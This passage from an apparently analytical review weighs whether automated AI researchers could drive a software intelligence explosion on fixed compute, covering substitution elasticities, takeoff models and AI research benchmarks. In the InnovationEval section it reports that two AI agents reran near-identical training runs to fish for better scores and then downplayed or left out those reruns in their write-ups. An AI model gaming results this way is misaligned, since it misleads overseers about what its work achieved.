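|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
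| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | about 6 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | about 100 | 15 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | none | none |

Writers at Epoch AI made this objection in a post that Davidson quotes in a note for Forethought. They acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, and used one from American manufacturing as an example. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in that sector, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With that value, the Epoch AI writers thought, an explosion would stop before software had become ten times as efficient.

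Davidson couldn't tell where the tenfold figure came from, but tracking r gives a similar answer. In the model, r is proportional to the percentage by which 1% more labour raises research effort. That percentage is constant if the elasticity is exactly 1, but if ρ is negative (an elasticity below 1), it falls as labour outgrows compute, because each extra researcher has fewer chips to work with.

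Suppose r starts at 1.2, with equal weights. It drops below 1 once labour has grown 2.3-fold if ρ is −0.4, or 5.4-fold if ρ is −0.2. A 900-fold jump in labour would therefore push r below 1 immediately. Software progress would then be perhaps 5 or 10 times as fast as before, but it would slow from the start. At the upper end, three years of progress in one year would still be possible, but ten would be very unlikely.

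The objection is even stronger if compute has a larger weight than labour. Davidson treats the weights as less important than ρ, but raising compute's weight from a half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reaches a sceptical conclusion by a different route. Using the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, its current strength would be between 0.1 and 0.2, lower than every estimate of r in the first table. He emphasises that ideas get harder to find and that companies already need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace. If that is right, an intelligence explosion would not happen even without a hard ceiling.

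Naam still expects AI to improve extremely quickly by the standards of other technologies, and notes that forecasters have often underestimated it. His estimate also relies on current data, and nobody has yet observed a company whose AI systems do all of its research.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson first questions whether estimates from manufacturing apply. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Labour and capital also tend to be easier to substitute for each other in longer-run estimates. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that businesses need time to find methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Automated researchers might find such methods in days or weeks.

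These are good reasons to distrust the figure of −0.4, but they don't show that the true value is closer to zero. To show that, Davidson needs his more specific replies about how AI research works.

#### More efficient software allows more experiments

Davidson argues that a fixed supply of chips need not hold back research, because research needs experiments and their number can still grow. A laboratory that makes its software twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips.

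If experiments and labour both grow in step with software, neither becomes scarce relative to the other, and the ceiling disappears. The condition for acceleration is also easier to meet, because r becomes k/b instead of ak/b. With the value Whitfill and colleagues quote, r is about 0.95, and with Davidson and Houlden's it is about 2.4.

Sceptics can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning those close in size to the largest training runs. If each such experiment takes 1% of a company's compute, the company can run at most a hundred at once. More efficient software makes each experiment more informative about powerful models, but doesn't let the company run more of them at once.

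Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If the number of these experiments limited progress, progress should have slowed.

That fall is strong evidence against the claim that the number of near-frontier experiments determines the pace of progress. But the experiments also became much larger as their number fell. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year, an experiment that takes a fixed share of it uses about 3,000 times as much compute after five years. Some improvements help more at larger scale, so larger experiments may have made up for there being fewer of them. With a fixed stock of chips, near-frontier experiments could become neither larger nor more numerous, which has no precedent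 in the past decade.

#### Smaller experiments

Automated researchers could also learn from small experiments instead of large ones. Human researchers have limited time, so they may run one compute-intensive experiment when they could have learned as much by carefully analysing a hundred small ones. Abundant automated labour would make that analysis easier to do.

How well small experiments work depends on the kind of improvement. A small test was enough to find the Transformer, but such a test may miss a method that helps only in large runs, and could even lead researchers to reject it. Forethought's podcast episode on bottlenecks discusses this as a problem for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. Small experiments can therefore replace near-frontier ones only for improvements that are visible at small scale or whose benefit grows smoothly enough to predict.

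#### Smarter researchers

Economists' estimates describe what happens when a business gets more workers, but an intelligence explosion would also make the workers smarter and faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers imagined that everyone at their company was as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast.

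This reply is stronger against the near-frontier answer than the last two. If a company can run only a hundred large experiments at a time, who chooses them matters even more. A better researcher may drop a bad idea after an hour's thought or stop a failing run on its first day, which frees compute for other work.

The saving has a limit because even a perfect researcher would have to confirm some results at scale. The survey's figure is a guess by eight people, and it covers only a change in ability within the human range. Nobody knows how much further a superhuman researcher could reduce the number of experiments.

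#### Routes that need little compute

Some improvements hardly need new training experiments. A company can build better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, check its work and divide up a task. It can also have a model produce data to train its successor. Davidson argues that the formula for research effort treats one scarce input as holding everything back, while AI progress may need only one good route out of several. Companies would turn to whichever route made the best use of abundant labour.

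The near-frontier answer is weakest for scaffolding and data, because large training runs were never the main input to them. But scaffolding and data seem more likely to give a large initial boost than to sustain an acceleration through many factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that improvements after pretraining could have strongly diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same. Producing training data and testing whether it helped also take compute.

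#### Ceilings that seem too low

Davidson also thinks most economic estimates put the maximum speed-up implausibly low. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress by a factor of less than 10, and somewhat implausible that the factor would be less than 30. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. They could, for example, optimise every part of the system and design much better experiments, and few of their options have an equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

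He accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the ceiling is low. His judgement about speed also constrains ρ less than it appears to, because the implied ρ depends on the weights too. A ceiling of 30 implies a ρ of about −0.2 if compute has half the weight, and about −0.12 if it has two-thirds.

### How likely a large explosion is

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would therefore not slow an explosion much until its late stages. The formula gives similar results at both ends of that range when labour rises tenfold, with research effort rising 2.8-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2-fold at ρ = 0. With a thousand times the labour, research effort rises 10-fold and 32-fold, and with a hundred thousand times, 20-fold and 316-fold. The threefold difference at a thousand times the labour is already considerable, and full automation might bring nearly that much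 labour at once.

His overall estimate, which he calls very tentative, is a 10 to 40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. By an explosion he means that effective training compute rises by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year, with no additional hardware. If effective compute normally rises tenfold each year, that is five years of progress in one. Four months later, he and Houlden forecast a less extreme outcome at 60% and a more extreme one at 20%. His earlier range overlaps with the span between those figures.

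The replies seem strong enough to reject a ceiling as low as two, but not to set the elasticity at 1. Better researchers and research that needs less compute would probably make progress several times faster on fixed chips. Reaching five orders of magnitude would also require r to stay high while labour outgrew compute by a factor of thousands. That depends mostly on the two replies with the least support, that researchers could run smaller experiments and that they could run more of them. The lower half of Davidson's range therefore seems more reasonable than the upper half. Statistical estimates of the elasticity, such as Whitfill and Wu's, could in principle resolve the question, but they range from almost no substitution to easy substitution.

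### Efficiency and capability

Eth and Davidson start from AI that can already do all AI research. Tadepalli considers the period before that, and argues that the usual model treats researchers as more interchangeable than they are. The model treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

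Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, none of which can fully replace another. It defines capability as the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, AI systems do their tasks faster and faster, but people still have to finish the rest. AI systems that become more capable without becoming more efficient can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same chips over all of them. Its number of automated researchers stays the same while ideas get harder to find.

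Efficiency and capability each have their own r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5 times) by the logarithm of yearly research staff growth (about 2.4 times) and gets 1.07. For capability, he combines the growth of METR's time horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's test. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives an r of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

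He then drew the inputs 200,000 times from the ranges he considered consistent with the evidence.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both improve fast enough, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the weaker side, which holds in 80% of draws. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress lead to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

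The central figure for efficiency, 1.07, is so close to 1 that other reasonable inputs can easily move it well above or below 1. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's staff grew 1.6 times a year, which would raise the figure to nearly 2. Keeping Tadepalli's staff growth but using the rate at which software has improved at a fixed, small scale, 1.6 to 1.9 times a year, would lower it to between 0.5 and 0.75. The second change seems more relevant to an explosion, because the scale of hardware would then be fixed.

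The model also doesn't test the compute objection, because it includes compute only as the chips that run automated researchers, not as an input to experiments. The calculation divides efficiency gains by staff growth alone, so it attributes to researchers everything that extra experiments contributed. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out experiment compute, and describes the work as a theory of how AI labour could contribute to an explosion. Adding a second scarce input could only make the conditions harder to meet.

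His model also has a bias in the other direction. In his model, AI never does all of the research, and superhuman judgement about which directions to pursue counts only as greater efficiency. Anyone who expects such judgement to be the main cause of the explosion will find the 49% too low.

### What a tenfold cut in compute would do

An intelligence explosion might not require new chips, but it could still depend heavily on how many chips a company already has. Once AI systems do the research, the same chips run the AI researchers, their experiments and the training of new models, so a tenfold cut in chips would reduce all three.

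A simple extension of the standard model gives the size of the effect. Suppose a company trains its models continuously, and a new method improves only the training done after its discovery. Suppose also that the amount of compute for every use falls tenfold and stays at that level.

1. Training adds a tenth as much effective compute as before, so progress at first becomes ten times slower.
2. Software keeps improving, and each remaining FLOP of training achieves more. Progress recovers until effective compute grows at the same percentage rate as software. Call the lasting slowdown N.
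3. The company now reaches each level of capability later, with a tenth of the training compute but better software. For the growth rates in step 2 to match, its software must be 10/N times as efficient as it would have been at that level without the cut.
4. Research effort is lower by a factor of 10^k, because experiment compute and automated labour have both fallen tenfold. Further ideas are also harder to find by a factor of (10/N)^b, because the software is more advanced.

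Software progress is therefore slower by the product of the two factors in step 4. Setting that equal to N gives

N = 10^((k+b)/(1+b))

With Davidson and Houlden's central values, 0.6 for k and 0.25 for b, N is 4.8. If k stays at 0.6 and k/b is 0.95, the value Whitfill and colleagues give, N is 5.7. Progress that would have taken one year would thus take about five or six. If k/b stays at 0.95 and k varies from 0.4 to 0.8, N is between 3.8 and 7.8.

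AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027*, which Davidson and Houlden cite, guessed at a much smaller effect. They thought that having a tenth of the compute would make their progress 40% slower, which corresponds to an N of about 1.7. But they were thinking of their own experiments, and human researchers who lose chips can still think as well as before. A company with automated researchers would also lose most of those researchers, because they run on chips too.

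By the same formula, ten times as many chips would make an automated project about five or six times as fast. Automation could therefore make compute more valuable to a company even if it could improve its software for years without buying more chips. The real effect of a cut might be smaller if the company moved its remaining chips from training to experiments, or larger if some new methods required it to retrain a model from scratch.

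## How far research labour can stand in for compute

Whether automated researchers could keep speeding up progress with a fixed supply of chips depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute. Until 2025, people debated a figure estimated from American factories. Whitfill and Wu made a first estimate using data from AI companies. They got 2.58 in one case, which would make labour an excellent substitute for compute, and −0.10 in another, which would make extra labour almost useless without more compute.

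### Inferring the elasticity from what companies buy

The method relies on prices. Computing gets cheaper every year, while researchers don't. A company that can easily use compute in place of researchers will respond by buying much more compute per researcher. If each researcher needs a fixed amount, the company will keep roughly the same mix and save money. Assuming that companies choose the cheapest mix for the research they want to do,

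ln(research compute per employee) = s × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

where s is the elasticity. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute. If s is 1, companies use ten times as much compute per employee and divide their budgets as before. If s is 0.5, they use about three times as much, and pay takes a growing share of the budget. If s is 2.58, they use about 380 times as much, and compute takes over the budget.

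Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Most of the data come from DeepMind and OpenAI. Each company has its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the slope. The method assumes that AI did none of the research in this period. Whitfill and Wu consider this assumption borderline for 2024, but leaving that year out hardly changes the results.

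### Why the same data give opposite answers

The estimate of 2.58 is based on research compute measured in FLOP. Whitfill and Wu also offer an alternative that counts near-frontier experiments. They divide research compute by training compute, then multiply by a factor x for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of a near-frontier one, x is 1,000.

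This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model rules out negative elasticities, but the standard error is 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data, so the true value could be anywhere from zero to about 0.7.

A hypothetical company shows how the two answers arise. Over some years, its staff grows tenfold at constant pay, and the price of compute falls to a tenth. Its research compute and largest training run both grow a thousandfold.

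| Change over the period | Counting FLOP | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity used | 1,000 times | none |
| Price of each | a tenth | 100 times |
| Quantity per employee | 100 times | a tenth |
| Wage relative to price | 10 times | a hundredth |
| Implied elasticity | 2 | 0.5 |

In both columns, spending on compute grows a hundredfold and spending on pay tenfold. If a company spends a rising share of its budget on an input that is getting cheaper, that suggests the input is a good substitute for the others. If the input is getting more expensive, the rising share suggests that the others can't easily replace it. Between 2014 and 2024, FLOP became cheaper and near-frontier experiments became more expensive, so the same shift in spending can support either conclusion, depending on whether compute is measured in FLOP or in experiments.

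### When each answer would allow an explosion

Whitfill and Wu also derive the conditions for a software intelligence explosion on fixed chips. In the standard model, k is the return to research effort, b is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and a is the weight of labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| above 1 | k/b is above 1 |
| exactly 1 | ak/b is above 1 |
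| below 1 | b is below zero |

If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, labour alone can eventually sustain research, so the weight given to labour doesn't matter. If it is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If they did, a constant number of human researchers could cause explosive progress without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

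A high elasticity makes an explosion possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the two earlier values of k/b, 0.95 and 2.4, fall on either side of 1. A low elasticity rules out endless acceleration but still allows a large, temporary one.

### How much the estimates can bear

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Version | Counting FLOP | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
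| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes the results as similar throughout, but the 0.89 is on the other side of 1 from the main estimate. Calculating the price of compute differently is enough to turn substitutes into weak complements. Both the 0.89 and the 1.49 are also within about one standard error of 1. The version that favours an explosion therefore doesn't firmly establish that labour is a good substitute for compute.

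The near-frontier estimate has a different problem. Companies don't publish figures for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Since the regression also controls for training compute, it has only headcount left to explain.

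The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies didn't hire noticeably fewer people when pay rose relative to the price of compute. It isn't direct evidence about experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the constant ratio could make this estimate "badly wrong".

The constant ratio also weakens an argument against the FLOP version. Whitfill and Wu argue that if that version were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the result, and it does. But their figures for research compute are training compute divided by three, so any error in the training figures is also in the research figures, and the two would move together whichever version was right.

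The other data are rough too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff as well as researchers, which is a problem unless researchers' share of staff stayed constant. That seems unlikely at OpenAI, which began as a research laboratory and later started selling ChatGPT. Financial statements give total pay at DeepMind for 2014 to 2023 and at OpenAI for 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu estimated the rest from job advertisements, salary websites, visa records and news reports. They also had to guess which chips each company was using.

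Cause and effect are also hard to separate. If researchers become more productive, a company may both pay them more and give them more compute, which would look like substitution in the regression. The correction in the last row of the table uses local wages for skilled workers, which affect what AI companies must pay but shouldn't otherwise change how they do research.

That correction probably can't account for the discovery in the same years that larger models work better, which would have led companies to buy far more compute per employee even if its price had never fallen. All the evidence also comes from a decade in which compute became cheaper relative to labour. Automated researchers would make labour cheaper relative to compute, and nobody knows whether companies would substitute labour for compute as readily as they did the reverse.

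### How companies divide their R&D compute

The ratio of one to three looks doubtful for OpenAI even in 2024. Epoch AI worked from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors that September. The figures for the year, which included projections for the last quarter, were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it counted about $2 billion of research compute for 2024 and estimated total R&D compute at $5 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research.

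The estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of this is also rough. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion.

If everything apart from final runs counts as research, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research as on training, instead of a third as much. This comparison is more relevant because Whitfill and Wu took their training figures from published models. A constant error, even one this large, would change only the constant in their equation and not their elasticity, though a ratio that shifted over time would affect the elasticity.

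The ratio of research compute to training compute rose just after the data end. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, up from $5 billion. If research compute was also growing faster than training compute before 2025, the FLOP estimate would be too low.

The two smaller companies that Denain and Wu studied, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on R&D compute in a year. MiniMax's final training runs made up an estimated 23% of its spending, a higher share than at the other companies, but much of that comes from an uncertain estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models' final runs, the share falls to about 12%, the same as Z.ai's, although the total still includes the Hailuo experiments.

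OpenAI's budget was roughly 25 to 35 times as large as the other two companies'. If companies of such different sizes all spend several times as much on other R&D as on final runs, the need for experiments may grow with the size of the model, as assumed in the near-frontier version. Three companies are too few to show this with any confidence.

### What researchers expect

How researchers cope with a shortage of compute is also evidence of how far labour can replace it. For its *Compute Survey 2022*, CSET asked AI researchers about this in June and July of that year, before ChatGPT came out. Respondents cited a lack of data more often than a lack of compute as a reason for rejecting a project. But according to Gilbert + Tobin, over three-quarters cited compute as a reason for revising one. Researchers who are short of compute thus often find another way to do the work, which is a form of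 substitution, though the survey doesn't show how much worse the revised projects were.

CSET also found that the heaviest users of compute worried most about not having enough, and more often made extra compute their top budget priority. Researchers at the leading AI companies are more like these heavy users than like the average respondent.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* draws on interviews in which five researchers imagined having abundant AI labour. They expected better-designed experiments, fewer subtle bugs and faster analysis of results, but were unsure whether many small experiments could replace large ones.

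The researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought their progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. Under the formula for research effort, with a weight of two-thirds on compute and a k of 0.6, a tenfold cut in experiment compute alone would at first slow software progress by 69% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 60% if it is 1, and by 42% if labour and compute are perfect substitutes.

The researchers' guess therefore implies that labour can very easily replace compute, unless compute matters less to research than its share of spending suggests. But the guess is about losing compute, when researchers can drop their least useful experiments. They might find it much harder to benefit from a thousand new colleagues with no extra chips.

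For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Limited compute came up in ten interviews, but mainly as a reason for companies to keep their best models for their own research instead of serving customers. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, companies will have a strong reason to buy AI labour, even if they can't expand their experiments.

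### Evidence since 2025

Nobody seems to have produced a better estimate of the elasticity since. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu worked on with Cunningham and other economists, calls their 2025 findings inconclusive. It adds that it is still unclear whether larger training runs require more experiment compute, the point on which the two versions differ.

They do report that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run AI models for internal coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. Under Whitfill and Wu's method, a company that spends a growing share on AI labour as that labour gets cheaper is treating it as a substitute for experiments. But AI labour also became much better over those months, and the share probably started out tiny. It would be more informative to see whether the share keeps rising or levels off because AI labour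 needs chips for its experiments.

METR tested how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, on a budget that covered both experiments and the agents' own running costs. People who had worked on the same problem suggested that each 1% gain in speed cost about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars.

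Since the extra money could also buy chip time, the agents probably lacked good ideas or judgement more than compute. But the agents' cost curve comes from a single run on a small model, and stronger agents might keep making progress for longer.

The kind of labour may matter as much as the amount. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separates coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, faster coding helps less and less as a company runs short of compute for experiments, while better taste gets more out of each experiment. The model's fastest accelerations usually come from taste alone. Only some of its numbers come from data, and the rest are guesses. One of the forecasters thinks the model may be too pessimistic, because companies with vast amounts of labour could move to research that needs less compute. Whitfill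 and Wu can't test any of this with their data, because they treat all employees as equally skilled.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues describe one possible design, in which a company randomly assigns its research teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compares their progress. This would be expensive, but using AI systems as the labour would make it cheaper, because the company could multiply a team's labour by ten without hiring anyone.

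The most useful test would show whether extra labour helps more in teams with little compute or in teams with plenty. Suppose some teams start with equal amounts of labour and compute, while others have ten times as much compute. We compare each group with similar teams that have ten times the labour. If labour and compute have equal weights, the formula predicts these gains in research effort from the extra labour.

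| Elasticity of substitution | Teams with little compute | Teams with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 5.5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 2.3 times |

If extra labour helped teams with plenty of compute more than teams with little, that would support the people who expect compute to hold back automated research. The opposite result would support those who expect an intelligence explosion. Duplicated work would shrink the gains in both groups but would not change which group gained more, so the comparison is much easier to interpret than a single figure for how much extra labour helps.

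A trial like this could still miss the effect of scale if every team worked on small models. The company could give teams the same amount of compute for experiments but assign them models of different sizes to improve. Teams with larger models should fall behind if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, because each experiment would use more of their compute budget. If only the total amount of compute matters, they should find improvements about as quickly as the other teams.

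Researchers could also test directly whether small experiments predict large ones. A company could rank new methods using small runs, then train a much larger model with each one to see whether the ranking held. If it held reliably, that would show that research needs fewer large experiments than sceptics think.

But that alone would not show that labour can replace compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a constant x changes neither the elasticity nor the conditions for an explosion, however large it is. Automated researchers would have to make x grow. A better test would be to give some teams much more labour and see whether they could predict equally well from smaller runs. If ten times the labour let a team use experiments a tenth of the size, labour would be replacing compute almost one for one. If the extra labour did not improve predictions from small runs, the company would still need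 the large ones.

Such a trial would have to last long enough for researchers to change direction. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past improvements may have favoured large training runs because researchers expected compute to keep growing. Under a lasting limit they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. A team that loses compute for a month will probably just run fewer of the experiments it had planned, so a short trial could understate how well labour would substitute for compute over several years.

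## Whether AI systems produce new research ideas

Automated researchers could make up for scarce compute only if their ideas are worth testing. AI systems can already write many reasonable proposals at little cost and carry out experiments well. They are less reliable at choosing which proposals are worth the compute. Outside mathematics, there is little evidence that they produce ideas unlike anything already published.

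Research requires at least four abilities: proposing ideas, choosing among them, carrying out experiments and judging the results. Ideas would stop being scarce only if AI could both propose and choose them. If it could only propose ideas, people with limited time to read them would still have to pick out the few worth testing. Laboratories would work through their existing ideas faster and then run short if AI could only carry out experiments. They also need to judge results correctly to learn from their tests.

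### Rediscovering a recent method

InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, requires all four abilities. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models had no internet access and had not seen the SDPO paper.

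On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and some of its gain came from repeating runs. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye estimated the figure at 15%, and even that seems to have come from Sol's existing knowledge of older methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only briefly in its final write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

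Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to use SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in carrying out an idea, so the 15% doesn't measure inventiveness alone.

The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because SDPO is a single published success and most human ideas never get that far. A fairer test would give several human teams the same 3,000 hours and count how many found something as good as SDPO, and many would probably fail.

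A second test had similar results. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents spent six days and thousands of dollars of compute on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors judged that they made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and authors who have already settled on one answer may undervalue a different one.

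### Proposing ideas

Agents do better when they only have to suggest a worthwhile experiment. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for small experiments that would show whether a research direction deserved more work. The models proposed 415 experiments, and separate AI agents carried out nearly all of them. AI auditors judged 194 sound, valuable and new, at a cost of less than $10 each.

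Most of these ideas were modest. The papers were only weeks old, so "new" usually meant that nobody had published the experiment yet. AI reviewers thought only 73 of the 194 ideas both went beyond the original paper and would not have occurred to most researchers. Proposals can also look better than they turn out to be. Kanke cites an earlier comparison in which experts rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost that advantage once researchers carried them out.

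In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) looked for more original ideas. They gave AI models and human experts eight AI research tasks, then had a model search the literature and sort the solutions into four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Share of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | follows an existing recipe | 20% |
| Composed | combines published parts in a new way | 72% |
| Modified | changes the structure of a published part | 8% |
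| Invented | contains a part that is not in the literature | none |

None of the 540 AI solutions in the sample counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful AI runs. But the human experts invented nothing either. They had at most 40 hours of computing on one chip, which may be too little for anyone to develop a new method. The more successful AI runs did rely less on tuning and more on new combinations.

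It is unclear how much AI progress depends on invention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer come years apart and that most progress in between is incremental. If so, AI systems could produce much of the progress by tuning and combining existing methods.

However, most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from two improvements, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Researchers found the better balance by careful measurement, and today's AI systems might well find another improvement of that kind. There is less reason to expect them to invent a new architecture that improves efficiency as much as the Transformer did.

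### Choosing among ideas

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two research proposals. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, and the test used 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored clearly higher. The best model, Fable 5, picked the higher-scoring proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

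Guessing would give 50%, and each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have been little better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

TASTE measures agreement with people's opinions, which may be wrong. The researchers' estimated agreement with one another was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Discussing them and focusing on judgements they felt sure of raised it to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a large difference in scores raised it further. There may be no expert consensus for a model to match on many ordinary choices between proposals.

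Kanke compared choices with the results of running the experiments. Each agent ranked its own five proposals, and its top choice matched the auditors' top choice more often than a random pick would have. But the evidence did not show that using the agent's ranking worked better than simply taking the first proposal it wrote.

Models may also rate research proposals too favourably. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 machine-learning proposals to test whether models can recognise unsound methods before anyone spends money on them. According to Kanke, the models were strongly biased towards approval. This bias would limit how much compute they could save by screening proposals.

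#### Picking the next step

Anthropic has more encouraging evidence from its own researchers' work with Claude. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave several models the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. This judge rated the proposal from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, as better 51% of the time. By April 2026, the figure for Mythos Preview was 64%.

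Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the rise from 51% to 64% doesn't mean that Claude now chooses better than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic says in a footnote that at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If half of a researcher's decisions were good and half were bad, Mythos Preview would win about 42% of the comparisons.

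Nobody tested whether the models' suggestions worked. Still, the increase suggests that models are getting better at noticing when a line of research is going wrong. That could save compute even if people continued to set the direction.

#### Choosing experiments with quick feedback

Jaffe and Sherburn obtained the best results for AI. In their test, a model decides which experiments to run, while a separate AI system writes all the code. They measure how much compute the model needs to match the best human expert on each task. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a range from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models on this measure has doubled every three months since December 2025.

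This kind of substitution would ease a compute shortage. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures model, the chance that better research taste alone would sustain an explosion rose from 51% to 88%. They call this extrapolation naive, and it assumes the trend would also hold for much larger experiments at AI companies.

The tasks suited AI well because someone else had chosen the problem, each experiment ran on one chip, and an accurate score came back within minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the effect.

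The quality of the models' final solutions has also doubled only about every 15 months, much more slowly than their efficiency. AI systems are therefore getting faster at matching experts' results, but they are not far surpassing them. They also judge results less carefully than the best human researchers, who measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance.

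### Problems with a clear measure of success

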